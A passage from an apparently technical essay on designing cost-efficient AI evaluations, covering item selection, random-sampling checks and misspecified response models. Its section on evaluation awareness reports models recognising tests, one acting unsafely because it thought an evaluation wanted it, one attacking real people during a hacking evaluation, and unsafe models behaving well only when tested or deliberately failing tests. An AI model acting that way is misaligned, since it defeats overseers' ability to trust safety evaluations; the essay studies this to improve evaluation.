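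On four benchmarks, with between 103 and 1,500 configurations to choose from, the method often found one almost as good as the best for 1–2% of the cost of testing everything. The stopping rule typically ended testing at 1–10% of that cost. The rule depends on how much money a given gain in score is worth, which Xie and colleagues set by experiment. They tested in batches of two to eight questions, since larger batches save time when the questions run in parallel but leave fewer chances to adapt.

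A safety evaluator could use this method to find the prompt and tools with which a model performs a dangerous task best. The evaluator should then measure the model's performance with them in fresh trials, because the best-scoring configuration's result in the search is likely to be partly luck.

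## Checking the chosen tests against random sampling

The simplest alternative to a designed suite is to draw questions at random from a bank and report the average score. This needs no response model, no prior and no results from earlier models. The estimate is also unbiased, meaning its average over many random draws equals the model's score on the whole bank. If a model would pass 70% of a large bank, the estimate from 100 random questions has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points.

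A designed suite can be more precise than a random sample, but only if its response model roughly fits the AI model under test, and ACE's simulations can't show whether it does. An evaluator should therefore check that a designed suite beats random sampling on real results before trusting it.

### How to run the check

An evaluator who has full results for earlier models can replay them as if some of those models were new:

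1. Sort the models by release date, and set the newer ones aside as test models.
2. Fit the response model, set the prior and choose the suite using only the older models' results.
3. For each test model, look up its results on the chosen trials, and use them to estimate its score on the whole bank or to make the decision.
4. Do the same with random items that cost the same in total, and repeat this for perhaps 100 random draws.
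5. Compare the errors or losses of the two methods over all the test models, and again over only those that are stronger than every older model.

Splitting the models at random would make the test too easy, because it usually leaves some calibration models that are as new and as strong as the test models. Splitting by date makes the test harder but perhaps not hard enough, since developers also release small, cheap models that are weaker than the previous year's best. The separate comparison for stronger models comes closest to testing a new frontier model.

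Equal cost means equal tokens or dollars rather than equal numbers of items, because items differ so much in price. Krumdick and colleagues found that with GPT-4o, a question about faulty data tables cost 60 times as much as one about world religions. Ling and colleagues recommend reporting model calls, human review, calls to automated judges and elapsed time separately, and counting the cost of building and updating the suite.

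It also helps to score the random items both with a plain average and with the response model. If the model does as well on random items as on chosen ones, the benefit comes from its predictions rather than from the choice of items, and the evaluator can skip the search.

For a release decision, the designed suite and random sampling should be compared by their total losses. Suppose there are 40 test models and, as in the hacking example, an unnecessary safeguard has a loss of 1 and releasing a strong model without a safeguard has a loss of 12. If the designed suite leads to two unnecessary safeguards and one unsafe release, its total loss is 14. If random sampling leads to eight unnecessary safeguards and no unsafe release, its total loss is 8, so it does better despite making more mistakes. But this result depends on a single release, so the evaluator should also look at how close the other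 decisions were.

Differences in average error can also be due to chance. Suppose the designed suite's error is one point lower on average over ten test models, and the difference varies between models with a standard deviation of two points. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.63 points, so the advantage is only 1.6 standard errors. The evidence is even weaker if several of the ten are versions of the same model.

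A replay can use only trials that earlier models have already taken, so it can't test an ACE suite that includes new token allowances or newly written tasks. The evaluator could restrict the check to the recorded settings, or pay to run one recent model on a larger set of trials. If the designed suite fails the check, Ling and colleagues' advice for methods whose requirements are not met would apply: sampling more broadly at random, running the doubtful tasks directly, or giving no estimate.

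### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 items

The strongest published result for chosen items comes from Krumdick and colleagues' study of 65 language models. Their dataset, WILD, has 109,564 items from 163 tasks, each of which is a benchmark or a section of one. Their method chose items from 16 tasks and predicted a language model's scores on 112 others, using the response model described earlier that includes several abilities.

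They chose the items by V-optimality, which here means picking the item that most reduces the total variance of the predictions. Let **C** be the current covariance matrix of the ability estimates, and let the candidate item have loadings **k**, discrimination *a* and success probability *p*. The matrix **M** is the sum of *a*<sup>2</sup>**kk**<sup>T</sup> over the items whose results the evaluator wants to predict. With **c** = **Ck** and *w* = *p*(1 − *p*), the candidate's score is

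*wa*<sup>2</sup> **c**<sup>T</sup>**Mc** / (1 + *wa*<sup>2</sup> **k**<sup>T</sup>**c**)

This is the amount by which one trial would lower the total variance of the predicted log-odds.

For example, suppose the evaluator wants to predict ten items that depend only on general ability and two that depend only on coding ability, all with a discrimination of 1. Both abilities have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 12. A candidate that measures general ability, with a discrimination of 1 and a 50% chance of success, scores 0.25 × 10 / 1.25 = 2. A candidate that measures coding ability, with a discrimination of 2 and the same chance of success, scores 1 × 2 / 2 = 1. The coding candidate scores lower because fewer of the predictions depend on coding ability, even though it has four times as much Fisher information about that ability as the general candidate has about general ability.

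The average error of less than seven percentage points with 16 items, mentioned earlier, came from choosing each item this way, based on the previous results. With 128 items, the error was below six points. When the rule ignored token use, reducing the error to seven points took 141,000 tokens. Krumdick and colleagues then divided each item's score by the average number of tokens that earlier models had used on it, which reduced the total to 22,000 tokens. In the example above, this adjusted rule would choose the coding item if it took 120 tokens and the general item took 600.

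Random selection needed almost 400,000 tokens to reach the same error. The random items were scored with a response model too, so the saving in tokens comes from how the items were selected. Choosing the items that used the fewest tokens did much worse than weighing each item's information against its token use. The selection method also mattered less as the number of items grew. With 1,024 items, a separate regression for each task was more accurate than the ability model.

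The method also did well within a single benchmark, which is closer to the usual comparison with random sampling. With 16 items, its average error was 5.5 points, compared with 8.5 for a sample average adjusted towards earlier models' scores. With 128 items, the gap was smaller, with average errors of 3.4 and 4.1 points.

However, these results do not show that the method works for a new frontier model. Krumdick and colleagues split the models at random, so they tested predictions on new tasks but rarely on models stronger than all those in the calibration set. Their main analysis also leaves out reasoning models. In a preliminary check on only one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, they used eight tasks to predict its results on eight others, and the predictions were not significantly less accurate when it reasoned at length. Most items in WILD are short questions with clear answers, so the results may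 not carry over to long agentic tasks.

### Models stronger than the calibration models

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models on each. They ran every comparison twice, once with the models split at random and once calibrating on the weakest half of the models and testing on the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the methods.

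| Choice of items | Estimate | Random split, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random | Regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets | Regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Clusters of similar items | Regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Clusters of similar items | IRT and cluster weights | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
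| Random | Corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

On the random split, most of the improvement came from using regression to predict the full score, which reduced the error from 4.8 to 2.9 points without any selection. Searching 10,000 random sets for the best one reduced it by only another 0.2. But the regression was fitted to weak models, and the relation it found between sample and full score did not hold for strong ones. Quadrupling the number of items hardly helped, because the error was mostly bias.

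Only the corrected average beat the plain average for stronger models, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It is a form of augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), an estimator from statistics. The evaluator fits a regression that predicts the new model's result on each item from earlier models' results, and then calculates

estimate = average result on the sample + average prediction for the whole bank − average prediction for the sample

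Suppose a model passes 60% of 50 random items. The regression predicts 66% for those items and 62% for the whole bank, which suggests that the sample was four points easier than the bank, so the corrected estimate is 56%. If every prediction were ten points too low, the estimate would be the same, because it uses only the difference between the two predictions.

The correction helps less when the predictions are poor. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the results, the variance falls by up to about 36%, which is equivalent to adding 56% more random items. If the correlation is 0.3, the correction is equivalent to adding only about 10% more. For stronger models, the correction reduced the average error by 13% with 50 items but by only 2% with 200.

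Zhang and colleagues also state that random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method, even on the random split. Their averages support this for stronger models, where the error was 3.1 points with 100 random items and 4.0 with the best method on 50. But their averages contradict it on the random split, where the error was 3.3 points with 100 random items and 2.9 with regression on 50. The published abstract of *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* is slightly milder than the preprint. It states that few methods beat a plain average for stronger models, whereas the preprint stated that no earlier method did so consistently.

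Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAME*, reply that choosing items does help, including for stronger models. Their method groups together the items on which every earlier model got the same score. Each group has an unknown average score for the new model, with a normal prior centred on the earlier models' average. For pass-or-fail results, the prior covariance between two groups is

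*α* exp(−*βd*)

where *d* is the share of earlier models that passed one group and failed the other. The program learns *α* and *β* from the new model's results. It then chooses the item with the highest expected information gain about the overall score *R*:

gain = ½ log(variance of *R* now / variance of *R* after the trial)

Under the Gaussian model, this variance does not depend on whether the new AI system passes the item, so the program can calculate the gain before running the trial.

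When many items have the same record of passes and failures across earlier models, BayesAME goes back to random selection and switches to an estimate of the same form as the corrected average above. Ten earlier models can produce at most 1,024 different records, so in a benchmark of 12,000 questions many items must have identical records, and the method cannot distinguish them. Some of these items may still be much harder than others for the new model.

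Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested stronger models by holding out the ten best on each benchmark, discarding the next 20% and calibrating on a sample of the rest. They measured error over the whole range of sample sizes, with more weight on large samples. The next table shows how much BayesAME reduced this error relative to a plain average over a random sample, when calibrated on half of the available models. Graded scores are usually the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.

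| Benchmark | Pass-or-fail, random items | Pass-or-fail, chosen items | Graded, random items | Graded, chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 11% | 16% | 28% | 29% |
| BBH | 20% | 27% | 24% | 37% |
| MMLU-Pro | 17% | Reverted to random | 24% | 34% |
| MuSR | 24% | Reverted to random | 29% | 39% |
| ARC-Challenge | 31% | Reverted to random | 32% | Reverted to random |
| IFEval | 10% | Reverted to random | Not tested | Not tested |
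| Natural QA | Not tested | Not tested | 32% | 50% |

Cordero Encinar and colleagues conclude that their study overturns the doubts about selection. The evidence is good for graded scores, where choosing items added ten points or more to the reduction on four of six benchmarks. For pass-or-fail scores, the two studies disagree much less than they suggest. BayesAME chose items on only two of six benchmarks, and even on those, most of the reduction came from better estimation on random items. Many safety and agentic tests record only success or failure, and an outside evaluator may not have access to the probabilities needed for graded scores.

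Some other response models did poorly in the same experiments. With pass-or-fail scores and stronger models, IRT with random items had 1.1 to 3.5 times the error of a plain average. ProEval, the Gaussian process method described earlier, had 5 to 16 times the error, although the version tested lacked its rule for refusing to give an estimate. The measure's emphasis on large samples also puts ProEval at a disadvantage, because it aims to work with very small ones.

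*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) got its best results on pass-or-fail data by combining a flexible form of regression with a rule for picking items that predict the full score without duplicating one another. Adding the same regression to existing clustering methods also worked very well, so evaluators should probably improve how they estimate the full score before working on how they select items.

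### Correcting for uneven selection

The corrected average assumes that items are drawn at random. An evaluator who samples some items at a higher rate than others has to give the results on those items less weight. Suppose a bank has 200 hard items and 800 easy ones, and the evaluator draws 20 at random from each group. If the model passes 30% of the sampled hard items and 80% of the sampled easy ones, the plain average is 55%. Weighting each group by its share of the bank gives 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 80 = 70%, which is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate on the whole bank.

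This works only if every item has a known chance of selection above zero. ACE returns a fixed list, so any item not on the list has no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for its absence. An evaluator could instead let ACE set the number of trials in each difficulty band, with at least one per band, and then draw the items within each band at random.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a more flexible version. A second language model, the surrogate, predicts how badly the model under test will do on each item, and items with a higher predicted loss have a higher chance of selection. If the *m*th draw of *M* from a bank of *N* items had probability *q*, its result gets the weight

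*v* = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1)

If every remaining item is equally likely to be drawn, the weight is 1. On the first of 100 draws from 1,000 items, an item with twice the average chance gets a weight of 0.55, and one with half the average chance gets 1.90.

The weights make the estimate unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, although a poor surrogate can make the estimate noisier than one from random sampling. On four text-classification datasets, the method reduced the error by a median of 32% relative to random sampling. The surrogate could be a tenth the size of the model under test. An alternative that used the surrogate's predictions directly in the estimate usually did much worse.

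Wrong labels caused the clearest failure. An item has a low chance of selection, and therefore a large weight, when the surrogate and the model under test confidently agree on its answer. If the program draws such an item and its label is wrong, the large weight multiplies a very high loss, so a single item can distort the estimate. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 items with the highest losses in one dataset and found that 75% had wrong labels. Removing high-loss items solved the problem.

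Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, combine uneven selection with predictions from earlier models. Each draw produces its own estimate of the score. If the program draws item *j* with probability *q<sub>j</sub>*, the prediction for that item is *p<sub>j</sub>* and the result is *z<sub>j</sub>* (1 for a pass and 0 for a failure), the estimate is

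average prediction for the bank + (*z<sub>j</sub>* − *p<sub>j</sub>*) / (*Nq<sub>j</sub>*)

The final score is the average of these estimates, and it is unbiased however bad the predictions are. The expected correction is the sum, over all items in the bank, of each item's correction times its probability of being drawn. The *q<sub>j</sub>* cancel in this sum, leaving the true score minus the average prediction. Adding the average prediction back gives the true score.

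The test used about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, with the older half as history and the newer half as test models. With complete histories, the method was as precise as random sampling that used four to five times as many questions. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 1,500 questions gave as narrow an interval as about 7,500 random ones. The method's 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, and this rate did not change systematically for newer or more accurate models. The savings depend on the history, and with only 0.1% of the earlier results available, the advantage over simpler methods was small.

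This is encouraging evidence about newer models, but not a direct test of much stronger ones. Krumdick and colleagues note that most models on this leaderboard are adaptations of a few base models, so many of the newer models probably resemble older ones. Wu and colleagues report coverage broken down by model accuracy, but they average their main savings figures over all the test models.

The guarantee holds only if the program fixes the predictions and probabilities for each draw before seeing its result, allows the same question to come up more than once, and gives every question a reasonable chance of selection. By default, the program draws at random from the whole bank 5% of the time, which also limits each result's weight to 20 times what it would be under random sampling. The guarantee covers the score on a fixed bank with fixed results, so it does not cover behaviour outside the bank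 or variation between repeated attempts.

The intervals are also approximate and become exact only as the number of draws grows. The smallest budgets in the study were about 240 to 300 questions, where coverage fell short by less than one percentage point. Wu and colleagues calculate that one simple finite-sample guarantee would have a margin of 157 percentage points either way after 1,200 questions, which is useless. An evaluator with 50 expensive agentic trials should therefore treat these intervals with caution.

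### Keeping a random share of the budget

A replay on earlier AI models can't show that the response model fits the next AI model. An evaluator who uses ACE should therefore spend part of the budget on items drawn at random from the whole bank, and compare the results on those items with the predictions of the response model fitted to the designed trials.

Suppose a $10,000 budget pays for 500 trials at an average of $20 each. Suppose also that the model passes about half the bank, and that 500 designed trials would predict its score with a standard error of 2 points if the response model were right. The table shows three ways to divide the budget. The last column gives twice the standard error of the difference between the two estimates.

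| Random share | Random trials | Designed trials | Standard error, random | Standard error, designed | Gap of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 450 | 7.1 points | 2.1 points | 15 points |
| 20% | 100 | 400 | 5.0 points | 2.2 points | 11 points |
| 30% | 150 | 350 | 4.1 points | 2.4 points | 9 points |

Reserving 20% of the budget for random sampling seems a reasonable starting point. The designed estimate is then about 12% less precise than if the whole budget went to designed trials, but the random sample can reveal errors of roughly 11 points or more. A larger share makes sense if the new model is much stronger than the calibration models, or if the designed suite only narrowly passed the replay.

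Running the random trials early is better because there is still money to respond to the result. The evaluator could spend $2,000 on the 100 random trials and $4,000 on the first 200 designed ones, and hold back $4,000. Suppose the designed trials predict a score of 62% for the whole bank, but the model passes only 50 of the 100 random trials. With 200 designed trials, the combined standard error is about 5.9 points, so the 12-point gap is about two standard errors. The evaluator could then spend the remaining $4,000 on 200 more random trials, for a fresh estimate with a standard error of 3.5 points. If the two estimates had agreed, that money could have gone to designed trials as planned.

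The random trials can also correct the designed estimate. If the observed score on the 100 random items is 50%, and the response model predicts 64% for those items and 62% for the whole bank, the corrected estimate is 50 + 62 − 64 = 48%. The evaluator should fit the response model only to the designed trials, so that its predictions don't depend on the results used to correct them.

A random share of this size can easily miss rare failures. If none of the 100 random trials produces a harmful response, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 3%. To rule out a failure rate of 1%, an evaluator would have to spend about $6,000 of the $10,000 on random trials or find a cheaper test for that failure.

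## When the response model does not hold for the model under test

Random trials can show that a designed suite's estimate of a model's score on an item bank is wrong, but not whether the model will behave the same way outside that bank. ACE assumes that the same response curve holds for the model under test both during testing and after release.

A response model is misspecified if no values of its parameters make it true. This is worse than a wrong prior, which enough results will usually correct. With a misspecified model, more results lead the evaluator towards the parameter values that best fit the tests, and those values may poorly predict how the AI behaves in use.

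### New models with unfamiliar strengths

In the one- and two-parameter IRT models, an AI model with higher ability has a higher chance of success on every item. Real models do not always follow this pattern. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy did better on questions about adjective order and Smaug did better on logic puzzles about three objects.

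To describe such differences, Luo and colleagues place every model and every item on a two-dimensional map and subtract the distance between them, *d*, from the log-odds of success:

*p* = *σ*(*θ* − *b* − *d*)

A model whose ability exceeds an item's difficulty by 2 succeeds 73% of the time at a distance of 1 and 27% at a distance of 3. A response model with a single ability would predict the same success rate at both distances.

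Items that are close together on the map often have the same correct answer. The 250 items in a navigation task, for example, form two clusters, one of 145 items whose answer is "No" and one of 105 whose answer is "Yes". Some models seem to favour particular answers. On a task about humorous names, two versions of Mistral 7B got 109 and 113 of 250 items right, but one was about 30 percentage points more accurate when the right option was A, and the other was about 35 points more accurate when it was C.

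This could easily mislead a design search that ignores the answer key. Suppose a new model passes 90% of the navigation items whose answer is "No" and 50% of the others, for a true score of 73%. If the 20 most informative items happen to include 16 with the answer "No", the expected score on them is 82%. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the share of items with each answer. The scoring method also matters. Luo and colleagues found stronger clustering when they scored the option's letter than when they scored its text.

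For other kinds of interaction, the evaluator could treat the new model's position on the map as unknown and draw it in each simulation from the positions of the calibration models. The search would then favour suites that cover several regions of the map. This works only if the new model's position is near those of the calibration models. The study covers models from a public leaderboard, so it is uncertain how well its map would describe a new frontier model.

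### Changed prompts, tools and compute

A model tested in chat may behave differently when a customer connects it to other software. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) measured this with eleven laboratory and household tasks. Each task combines a harmless-sounding instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, the operator asks for the day's leftovers to go into a waste beaker, but one leftover is bleach and the beaker holds acid. Alt presented each task in six settings, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm, and gave the model the information about the hazard in all six.

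Across six models, the share of episodes with a hazardous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. The increase came from the three models with publicly available weights. The last column of the table gives the increase on the log-odds scale that IRT uses.

| Model | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe with simulated robot | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% | 5.3 |
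| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% | 2.5 |

The other three models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable increase. If robot control had shifted every model's log-odds by the same amount, the evaluator could have added one term to the response model. But the shift differed between models, so the evaluator could not have used results from earlier models to predict it for a new one.

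The shift also depends on the item. In one task, the robot is told to grasp a mug that is only a picture on a monitor, and trying to do so damages the screen. In chat, none of the 60 episodes was unsafe. When the models controlled the robot using a text log, which described the mug as "on the screen", 50 of 60 episodes were unsafe. In a task about lighting a candle under a curtain, the text log made the models safer. It gave the curtain's height above the candle, and 14 of 60 episodes were unsafe, compared with 57 of 60 when the models had to judge the height from a picture.

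Some changes make little difference. Alt ran DeepSeek through two programs for connecting a model to the robot, and counted 35 unsafe episodes in the simulator with one and 38 with the other. An evaluator can't tell which changes matter without trying them, so the settings in the suite should include the main ways customers will use the model.

Compute is easier to handle because the token allowance can be a coordinate in the design. But the data then support the curve only up to the largest allowance tested. If customers can afford ten times as many tokens, the evaluator has to extrapolate, and some of the hacking tasks mentioned at the start were solvable only with ten million tokens or more.

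A model's failure rate may not be stable, even within one product. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT after each of several releases. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from updates to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. A loss that depends on harm after release should therefore allow for a range of failure rates, even if the tests have measured one rate precisely.

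### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. It makes test results an unreliable guide to the model's behaviour in use, even when every visible setting is the same. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

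A model can consider that it may be under evaluation and still act as it would have anyway, so this awareness matters for the response model only to the extent that it changes the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a more relevant figure from Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model connected its awareness to a specific choice, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. However, cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

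In SayDo, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning showed awareness of a test and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and Alt concludes that awareness does not appear to influence outcomes systematically. The mix of settings may explain part of the gap. Models showed awareness in 19% of single-answer episodes but only 6% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. The single-answer episodes were also safer, with 21% unsafe compared with 43%. Even if awareness had no effect, these overall rates would make episodes with awareness look about five percentage points safer.

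Awareness can also accompany worse behaviour. In one episode, DeepSeek recognised a simulated evaluation, reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured bleach into acid. In a more serious case in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task during one of AISI's hacking evaluations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replicated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

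Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Awareness of being tested may not make every model look safer, so an evaluator can't correct all the scores in one direction.

### The two-test example with awareness

In the two-test example, one run of test B had an expected loss of 0.56, compared with 0.80 for withholding the model without testing it. The calculation assumed that B flags 60% of unsafe models. Suppose instead that unsafe models recognise the test and behave better during it, so that B flags only 30% of them but still flags 20% of safe models.

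An evaluator who trusts the design releases the model whenever B does not flag it. The chance of releasing an unsafe model is now 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which contributes 0.14 × 5 = 0.70 to the loss. Withholding safe models adds 0.16, for a total of 0.86, so the evaluator would have done better to skip the test and withhold the model. This is true whenever B's true detection rate is below 36%.

If the evaluator knew that the detection rate was 30%, B would do no harm. A clean result would leave an 18% chance that the model was unsafe, which is above the one-in-six limit for release, so the evaluator would withhold the model whatever the result. The loss would be 0.80, so the extra 0.06 comes from trusting the wrong rate.

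In practice, the evaluator doesn't know whether an unsafe model would recognise the tests. The next table shows what happens if recognition halves the detection rate of each run of A as well as B, but the evaluator still trusts the original rates.

| Suite | Never recognises the tests | 50% chance of recognition | Always recognises the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| B once | 0.560 | 0.710 | 0.860 |
| A twice | 0.568 | 0.684 | 0.801 |
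| No test, withhold | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

B's narrow advantage over two runs of A disappears once the chance of recognition exceeds about 12%. For most tests, nobody has measured this chance or the size of the effect, so the ranking of the two suites depends on the evaluator's guess.

Buying more trials can make matters worse. With 100 independent runs of B, the evaluator would release any model with fewer than 39 flags, and the simulated expected loss would be almost zero. But an unsafe model that B flags in 30% of runs would reach 39 flags in only about 3% of evaluations, so the real loss would be about 0.97.

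The evaluator might notice a problem in this case, because 30 flags is 2.5 standard errors above what a safe model should produce and about six standard errors below what an unsafe one should. If an unsafe model behaved exactly like a safe one during tests, it would produce about 20 flags, just as the response model predicts for a safe model. The evaluator would release every unsafe model, and the loss would be 1.00. More trials of the same kind would not help, because the unsafe behaviour would appear only outside tests.

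### Why optimal design magnifies a wrong model

The evaluator uses the response model first to choose the tests and then to interpret the results, as Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*. An error in the model can therefore lead the evaluator to leave out the tests that would have exposed it.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has an unsafe-action rate of about 2% in chat and 80% in robot control. If an evaluator's response model assumes that the two rates are equal, a chat trial is just as informative as a robot trial under that model. Chat trials are cheaper, so a search that accounts for cost would select only chat trials. The evaluator would then estimate a rate of about 2% for both settings, and more chat trials would only make them more confident in that estimate.

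The same thing can happen along a smooth curve. The D-optimal design for a time horizon of 27 hours uses tasks of about 4.5 and 160 hours. Suppose the model succeeds on 82% of the shorter tasks and 18% of the longer ones, as expected, but on only 30% of 27-hour tasks instead of 50%. Its true horizon would then be roughly 14 hours, but the estimate from the fitted curve would still be 27. With a thousand trials, the standard error would fall to 0.14 doublings, and the estimate would be more than six standard errors from the true horizon. Using a fifth of the trials for 27-hour tasks, as suggested earlier, would have made the error obvious.

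Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, break the error into parts. Let *f*\* be the true response curve, *g* the best curve that the response model allows, and *f̂* the curve fitted to the test results. The mean squared error of the predictions is

E[(*f̂* − *f*\*)<sup>2</sup>] = E[(*g* − *f*\*)<sup>2</sup>] + E[(*f̂* − *g*)<sup>2</sup>] + 2E[(*g* − *f*\*)(*f̂* − *g*)]

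where the averages are over the settings in which people will use the model. The first term measures how wrong the response model is at its best, and no choice of tests can change it. The second measures how far the fitted curve is from the best available one. The third is positive if the two errors tend to point in the same direction and negative if they tend to cancel.

For example, suppose half of DeepSeek's use will be in chat and half in robot control. The best single rate is 41%, which is 39 points from the true rate in each setting, so the first term is 0.39<sup>2</sup> = 0.152. Testing only in chat gives an estimate of 2%, which is 39 points below the best single rate, so the second term is also 0.152. The third term is zero in a model this simple. Testing only in chat therefore doubles the total error, to 0.304.

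### Sampling the settings of real use

Tang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error, proportional to the largest ratio between how often a setting occurs in use and how often it occurs in the tests. If robot control makes up 50% of use but 5% of the trials, its ratio is 10. The result requires every setting to have some chance of being selected, so it does not apply to a fixed list that leaves a setting out.

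Their repair is a new rule for choosing tests. It favors tests that are informative, represent the settings of real use, and tend to pull the fitted curve in the opposite direction to the model's existing error. In their experiments, the rule did better than choosing tests for information alone, for representativeness alone, or for those two together. The third property is hard to judge in practice, because the evaluator doesn't know the true curve and has to approximate the direction of the error.

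Reserving part of the budget for random trials is a simpler way to keep a suite representative, as long as the bank resembles real use. In the DeepSeek example, even ten random robot trials would produce about eight unsafe actions, far more than you would expect from the 2% rate in chat.

Representative sampling has two main limits. Barlas and colleagues note that it makes the design more robust but not the inference, so the evaluator still interprets the results with the wrong model. It also assumes that a given setting produces the same response in testing and in use. Evaluation awareness breaks this assumption. Even a suite that exactly matches the mix of real requests can give misleading results if the model can tell from something else in the suite that it is being tested.

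### Simulating results from a different model

ACE normally simulates results from the same response model that the evaluator will fit to the real ones. Overstall and McGree (2019), in *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model*, separate the two. A designer model generates the simulated results, and a fitted model, often a simpler one, turns them into estimates and decisions. When both models have the same unknown properties *θ*, the expected loss becomes

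*L*<sub>DF</sub>(*s*) = ∫∫ ℓ<sub>F</sub>(*s*, *y*, *θ*) *p*<sub>D</sub>(*y* | *θ*, *s*) *p*<sub>D</sub>(*θ*) d*θ* d*y*

The subscript D marks the designer model and F the fitted one. To use separate models in ACE, an evaluator only has to change the program that draws the simulated results. The designer model can be as complicated as the evaluator likes, because nobody has to fit it to data. For example, an evaluator could simulate results from an interaction map and analyse them with a single-ability model, to find a suite that gives good decisions even though the analysis is too simple.

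The table for the two-test example shows how this works for awareness. The losses in its middle column come from simulating unsafe models that have a 50% chance of recognising the tests, while the evaluator analyses the results as if no model recognised them. A search using these losses would choose two runs of A, whereas the original search chose B.

Overstall and McGree prove that analysing results with a simpler fitted model never gives a lower loss than analysing the same results with the designer model. For example, B has a loss of 0.86 in the table's last column, and analysing its result with the right detection rate reduces this to 0.80. An evaluator who can fit the richer model usually has no reason to decide with the simpler one.

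The earlier shortcut for reducing noise, which was to record the posterior expected loss of the chosen action, is safe only when the designer and fitted models are the same, so this method can't use it. With a detection rate of 30%, the shortcut gives B an expected loss of 0.56 instead of the true 0.86, because it calculates each loss using the fitted model's mistaken probabilities. The program has to record the loss for the model it simulated, even though this takes more simulations.

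The method can protect only against failures that the designer model includes. Someone has to think of evaluation awareness, specify how it affects each test and give it a probability. If an unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one during tests, the results can't help set that probability. The evaluator can still run the search with several probabilities and see at which ones the choice of suite changes.

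### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Another group of repairs changes how the evaluator learns from results. Gibbs inference replaces the likelihood, *p*(*y* | *θ*, *s*), in Bayes's rule with

exp(−*w* *ℓ*(*θ*; *y*, *s*))

where *ℓ* measures how poorly *θ* fits the results, and is separate from the loss for a wrong decision. The weight *w* sets how quickly the evaluator learns. If *ℓ* is the negative log-likelihood and *w* is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating.

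The value of *w* can change the decision. With *w* = 0.5, each result counts half as much, so in the hacking example three failures lower the chance that the model is strong to about 12% instead of 5%, and the evaluator needs five failures before dropping the extra safeguard. That margin is sensible if the response model is slightly wrong, but five failures are no better evidence than three if a strong model is deliberately failing the tests.

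*Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree, 2025) uses this kind of inference to choose designs. It warns that a Bayesian design can be highly tailored to a model that turns out to be badly wrong. The paper's method doesn't require a true value of *θ* to exist. It estimates the value that would give the smallest average loss on real results, so the evaluator can treat a time-horizon curve as a convenient summary without believing it is exactly right.

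The method still needs simulated results, which it takes from a flexible designer distribution. One option gives every setting its own average result, with no curve connecting them. For a time-horizon suite, each task length would then have its own success rate. These separate rates can't predict success at an untested length, but they allow for the steps and flat stretches that a logistic curve rules out. The evaluator also has to choose *w*, and Overstall and colleagues describe several methods without recommending one.

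Barlas and colleagues object that this approach simulates results from one distribution and interprets them with another. Their version, generalised Bayesian design, uses the same loss to choose tests and to update on their results. They illustrate it with a search for two hidden signal sources where some readings are corrupted. Ordinary Bayesian design failed to find both sources, while generalised design explored more widely and found them. In their experiments, generalised design tended to do better than ordinary Bayesian design when the model was wrong and could match it when the model was right.

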